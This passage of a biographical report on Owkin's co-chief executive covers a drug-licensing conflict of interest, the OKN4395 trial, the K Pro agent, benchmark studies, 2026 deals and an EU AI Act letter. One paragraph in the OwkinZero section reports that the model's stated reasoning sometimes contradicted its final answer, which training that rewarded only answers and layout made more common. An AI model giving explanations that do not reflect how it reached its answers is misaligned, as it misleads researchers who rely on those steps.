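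Jean-Paul Clozel also had a financial stake in both companies. He and his wife owned more than 20% of Idorsia at the end of 2025. With those holdings, every extra dollar Owkin paid Idorsia would gain the couple more than 20 cents through Idorsia and cost him six cents through Owkin. Owkin's other shareholders therefore had more reason to worry about an inflated price than Idorsia's did.

The terms do not look suspicious. Only $5 million of a possible $500 million was certain, and Owkin pays the rest only if the drug succeeds. That $5 million was also too small to rescue Idorsia, which was short of cash and lost 264 million Swiss francs in 2024. But there is no public sign that anyone independent compared the drug with alternatives or checked the price.

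In its announcement of May 23, 2024, Owkin named Idorsia as the seller but left out the family connection. In a heading, it credited its "AI Engines" with selecting the drug. According to the text below, the software ranked more than 30 cancers by how well they suited OKN4395, which helps decide where to use a drug already under consideration. The announcement does not describe a search across competing drugs. Owkin also attributed the molecule to ten years of work by Idorsia and its collaborators, as Clozel did again when the company announced the first patient. OKN4395 is therefore a test of whether Owkin's AI can choose the right patients for a drug that AI did not discover.

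OKN4395 is meant to help the immune system attack tumors. Some tumors contain a lot of prostaglandin E2, a signaling molecule that weakens T cells and other immune cells through two receptors, EP2 and EP4. Doctors can lower prostaglandin levels with COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers, but these have had safety problems. OKN4395 acts later in the pathway by blocking the receptors. Owkin licensed it as a drug against EP2 and EP4, then found that it blocks a third receptor, DP1, equally well. *OKN4395, a first-in-class EP2/EP4/DP1 triple antagonist reprograms prostanoid-driven immunosuppression* (2026) describes its effects in laboratory experiments. The role of DP1 in cancer is less well understood, so it is unclear whether blocking it is an advantage.

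Epkin, an affiliate of Owkin France, sponsors the human trial, called INVOKE. The first patient received the drug on January 22, 2025, according to MLO's *Owkin announces first patient dosed in Phase I AI-optimized clinical trial* (2025). Epkin plans to enroll 166 people with advanced solid tumors, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *A Phase 1, First-in-human Study of OKN4395 and Pembrolizumab*. In the first part, doctors raise the dose step by step, giving the drug alone or with pembrolizumab, a widely used immunotherapy. The second part adds four groups of patients. In August 2026 the medical database Genomenon still listed the trial as recruiting in the United States, Britain and Australia. Idorsia had recorded no milestone payment from Owkin by the end of June.

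For the second part, Owkin planned an external control arm, which uses data on similar patients from outside the trial to estimate what would have happened without the drug. This would improve on the azacitidine trial in Clozel's 2013 paper, which had no control group. It is still weaker than randomly assigning patients to treatments, because people who enter a trial often differ from other patients in ways their records do not capture.

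## His present work on AI agents, public positions and honors

Clozel now leads Owkin jointly with Pascal Weinberger. In September 2026, pharmaphorum's *Boehringer signs AI drug discovery deal with Owkin* (2026) called him co-chief executive. The arrangement seems recent, because Gustave Roussy (2026), a cancer center near Paris, still gave his title as co-founder and CEO on July 21.

### K Pro and Biological Artificial Superintelligence

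Owkin's main product is now K Pro, an AI agent for drug-company researchers. An agent is a program, built around a language model, that can plan a task and use other software to carry it out. K Pro grew out of K Navigator, an assistant for academic researchers that Owkin launched in May 2025. Owkin said then that a product for drug companies would follow soon, and it presented K Pro that October at ESMO, a large European cancer congress.

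Researchers can ask K Pro questions in plain language, without writing code. It chooses suitable data and tools, runs the analysis and shows its steps, so they can see where an answer came from. The data include MOSAIC, Owkin's tumor atlas, and customers can add their own. K Pro uses several language models for reasoning. They include OwkinZero, which Owkin trained on biological questions, and general models, according to Owkin's *Benchmarking Biology* (2026).

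Clozel has set four tests for a hypothesis that an AI produces. It should hold up in independent data, have a plausible biological mechanism, be supported by laboratory experiments, and prove true in patients. His own lymphoma research shows why the last test matters. By 2013 he and his colleagues had a mechanism and laboratory results to support giving azacitidine before chemotherapy, but it is still unclear whether the treatment helps patients.

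The company's long-term goal is what it calls Biological Artificial Superintelligence (BASI), which Clozel defines as an AI that reliably proposes new biology that proves correct. That definition is narrower than "superintelligence" suggests, and outsiders could check whether K Pro meets it if Owkin published the system's hypotheses before testing them and then reported how many held up. Owkin may be moving away from the term in its marketing. In its June 2026 press releases, it described itself as pioneering BASI, but in a September release it instead mentioned "the first automated AI scientist".

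Two Owkin studies provide most of the public evidence for these ambitions. Neither tested K Pro itself, and Clozel is not an author of either.

### OwkinZero's test scores

For their study *OwkinZero* (2025), Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues, all at Owkin, wrote eight sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects relevant to drug discovery, such as which genes are more active in a tumor than in healthy tissue, or which genes a drug would affect. The paper reports a total of over 300,000 questions, although the sizes it lists for the eight sets add up to about 286,000.

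The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The model wrote ten answers to each question, and a program scored each one out of four, with one point for the correct answer, one for choosing a valid option and two for the right layout. Training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

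For example, suppose all ten answers have the right layout and four are correct. The correct answers score 4 and the wrong ones score 3, so the average is 3.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.5. The method divides each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation, so a correct answer gets about +1.2 and a wrong one about −0.8. If all ten are correct, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method's advantage is that nobody has to write out the correct reasoning, which in biology is often unknown.

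Owkin ran all the tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the larger OwkinZero, the same Qwen3 model before training, and o3-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. Most questions had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Subject of the questions | OwkinZero-32B | Qwen3-32B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in different parts of a tumor | 99.5 | 63.0 | 68.6 |
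| Gene activity in tumors and healthy tissue | 59.5 | 51.7 | 50.0 |
| Features of genes in particular cancers | 50.8 | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Activity of groups of genes across cancers | 87.4 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Genes affected by blocking a drug's target | 98.1 | 56.9 | 51.0 |
| Cell pathways affected by a drug | 78.3 | 45.2 | 52.4 |
| Suitability of proteins as drug targets | 81.5 | 64.9 | 10.5 |
| Binding sites on proteins | 71.9 | 78.3 | 80.0 |
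| Average | 78.4 | 60.2 | 55.1 |

The smaller OwkinZero averaged 76.8%. Two other well-known models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, averaged 59.5% and 52.3%.

These averages exaggerate Owkin's lead over OpenAI's models. Bigaud and colleagues counted commercial models' safety refusals as mistakes, which explains o3-mini's 10.5% on drug targets. Without the drug-target set, o3-mini would average about 61% and OwkinZero about 78%. The gap would fall from 23 points to about 16, which is still large.

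A more important problem is that OwkinZero was trained on thousands of questions of the same kinds, and its rivals were not. The researchers deliberately left one subject, binding sites, out of its training, and on that subject it did worse than the Qwen3 model it was built from. The smaller version dropped more, from 70% to 55.5%. The study therefore shows that a company can train a fairly small model to do well on specific biological tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of a general ability to reason about biology.

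In one encouraging sign of a broader skill, a model trained only on questions about blocking drug targets also improved on questions about parts of a tumor, from 71% to 91%. But questions in both sets are often about which of two genes changes, so the model may have learned a shortcut that worked in both, such as favoring certain kinds of genes.

The nearly perfect score on parts of a tumor also calls for caution. The test had only 81 questions, and its correct answers came from the most extreme 1% of cases. The researchers excluded any pairing of a gene and a cancer that had appeared in training, but the same gene could appear in both training and test with different cancers. Many genes behave similarly across cancers, so the model could have remembered some of the answers. This cannot explain the 98% on blocking drug targets, where the researchers kept the genes and targets completely separate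 between training and test.

OwkinZero's explanations were less reliable than its answers. In one example, the model's reasoning led to "No", but its final answer was the opposite. Training on many subjects at once raised accuracy but often made such mismatches more common, which is unsurprising when the scoring rewards only the answer and its layout. Bigaud and colleagues used other language models to judge the reasoning and were cautious about the results. The problem still matters for K Pro, because a researcher who reads its steps needs to know that they led to its conclusion. Steps that consist of data and calculations are safer because someone else can repeat them.

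At K Pro's launch, Owkin said that OwkinZero reasoned about biology better than other leading language models. This fairly summarized the company's own tests of models available by mid-2025, but general models have improved greatly since then. Owkin has been working with the chipmaker NVIDIA since January 2026 to improve OwkinZero. In a June post, Owkin described a new comparison of an NVIDIA model, Qwen and several commercial models on questions about how cancer cells respond to drugs, but it gave no scores.

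### Can an AI agent learn from experiments?

Clozel has said that AI agents given laboratory feedback did 166 to 185% better than random selection. The figure comes from *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026), another study by Owkin staff. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic's general AI models, so the study did not test OwkinZero.

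The agents had to find genes that change how a cell looks. They worked with JUMP, a public collection of measurements from cells in which scientists had switched off one gene at a time, about 8,000 genes in all. The scientists had stained the cells with six dyes, photographed them and measured thousands of features, such as the brightness of the nucleus. In each of ten rounds, an agent chose 100 genes and received results showing which ones affected a given feature. Wainrib and colleagues tested the agents on ten features, ten times each.

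Random selection found 11.0 of the right genes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 20.4 using only its existing knowledge of biology, without any results. With results from earlier rounds it found 29.3, and 31.4 when it also had data on other changes in the cells and kept a running list of its hypotheses. The last two figures are 166% and 185% above random selection, so Clozel's numbers are correct. But about half of the improvement came from the model's existing knowledge, which alone put it 85% above random selection. With the results, it found 44 to 54% more of the right genes than without them.

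The best evidence that the agent learned from the results is a control in which the researchers shuffled them, so that the wrong genes appeared to have worked. With the shuffled results, the agent found only 18.4 genes. If the extra text in its instructions had helped only by triggering recall, the shuffled results should have helped too.

The agent learned a fairly simple strategy. When one protein in a group that works together had an effect, it tried the others. Its instructions recommended this, and the researchers also gave it a count of the most common beginnings of successful genes' names, which often identify related genes. The strategy is still useful, and a biologist might well do the same. Ten rounds cost only about $1.50. But this is far from proposing new biology, and even the best agent missed most of the right genes, finding about 33 of 152 for one feature.

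Earlier research had reached the opposite conclusion. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu tested open models and found that shuffling the results made no difference to the models' performance, and that standard statistical methods consistently did better. Wainrib and colleagues think the models in that study may have been too weak, and their own results partly support this. Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from feedback, finding 21.8 genes with it and 20.1 without. About 45% of the genes it proposed with feedback were not on the list of available genes, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. But the two versions differ in many other ways, so it is hard to know which improvement mattered.

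Language models working alone may not be the best way to choose which genes to test. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, a study from the biotechnology company Genentech, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) trained a specialized model on 1,349 past gene-switching experiments. A language model chose the genes for the first three rounds, when there were few results to learn from, and the specialized model then took over. Together the two models found 27.7% of the right genes after testing about 5% of the candidates, more than language models found alone. The Owkin study compared its agents with only one statistical method, which found 19.5 genes, and its authors acknowledged that a better version of that method might have narrowed the gap.

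The phrase "laboratory feedback" can also mislead, because the agents looked up existing results and nobody ran a new experiment. These results were immediate and free of the errors and delays of a working laboratory. The models may also have read about the JUMP data during training. Owkin's *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026) says that whether the advantage would survive in live experiments is an open question, and "the most important one". By Clozel's four tests, the study is still at an early stage. It used real biological data, but no hypothesis from an agent was tested in new laboratory experiments or in patients.

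### Agreements in 2026

Drug companies have nevertheless signed agreements with Owkin. AstraZeneca took a three-year license to K Pro in May and planned to build its own agents with it. In June Sanofi, which already owned shares in Owkin, agreed to a collaboration in which Owkin will build agents for its researchers. Sanofi's license is for five years, according to Owkin's announcement (2026), though some accounts give three, probably through confusion with AstraZeneca's.

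Boehringer Ingelheim followed in September, deciding to use K Pro more widely in its cancer and immunology research after trying it the year before, according to pharmaphorum. The price is not public. The decision is more useful evidence than a first contract because the company had already used the product, but only Owkin has described the pilot's results. The French drug company Servier then agreed to license K Pro and patient data for cancer research, Owkin (2026) announced on September 11.

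Two of the year's agreements were outside the drug industry. Owkin announced a partnership with Estonia on "sovereign AI in biology", a term that usually means AI under a country's own control. The other agreement is with the hospital Gustave Roussy. Doctors there will use K Pro at tumor board meetings, where specialists discuss patients' treatment, and researchers will test whether K Pro finds patterns in tumor data that standard software misses.

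The Gustave Roussy project could answer the question that Owkin's own studies leave open. Fabrice André of the hospital said it would let his teams "measure what AI adds on top of the methods we already trust". K Pro's users would make this comparison rather than its developers, but they are not entirely independent because Gustave Roussy also helped create MOSAIC.

### The letter on the EU AI Act

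In July 2025 Clozel signed an open letter in which European business leaders asked the European Commission to pause parts of the EU AI Act for two years. These were the rules for general-purpose models, due to apply that August, and for "high-risk" systems, due a year later. The signatories complained that European rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complicated, and argued that companies needed simpler rules and more time if Europe was to compete in AI. A group of 52 civil-society organizations and experts sent a letter opposing any delay.

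The signatories got part of what they wanted. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, but that November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Clozel had a business interest in the outcome. The Act's high-risk rules cover many AI diagnostics, including the kind that Owkin developed and later moved to its spin-off Waiv. The rules probably affect K Pro less, because the Act exempts AI made solely for scientific research. Owkin would find it harder to claim that exemption for a version that helps doctors choose treatments, as at Gustave Roussy.

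### Honors and appointments

In February 2025 the French daily *Le Figaro* named Clozel one of France's seven leading figures in AI, according to a notice from his own company (Owkin, 2025). This is his best-known recent honor, though it is press recognition rather than a prize.

The evidence for his advisory posts is weaker. Torre, the unverified career profile, lists him as a board member of Université Paris-Saclay from April 2024, a member of the "brain trust" of XPRIZE, which runs technology competitions, from June 2024, and an adviser to the investment firm EQT from January 2025. It also lists him as co-founder and executive chairman of a company called Septhom from January 2025. His speaker biographies for conferences such as HumanX and the Sifted Summit are event publicity, so they do not count as honors either.

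The Paris-Saclay post would matter most, because Université Paris-Saclay also has a partnership with Owkin to give students and researchers a free version of K Pro. In the university's announcement, which identified him as Owkin's co-founder and CEO, Clozel said Owkin had designed K Pro to make key scientific tasks twenty times faster, which is a goal and not a measured result. If he was on the university's board when it made the agreement with Owkin, he had an interest on both sides, much as his father did when Idorsia licensed its cancer drug to Owkin.
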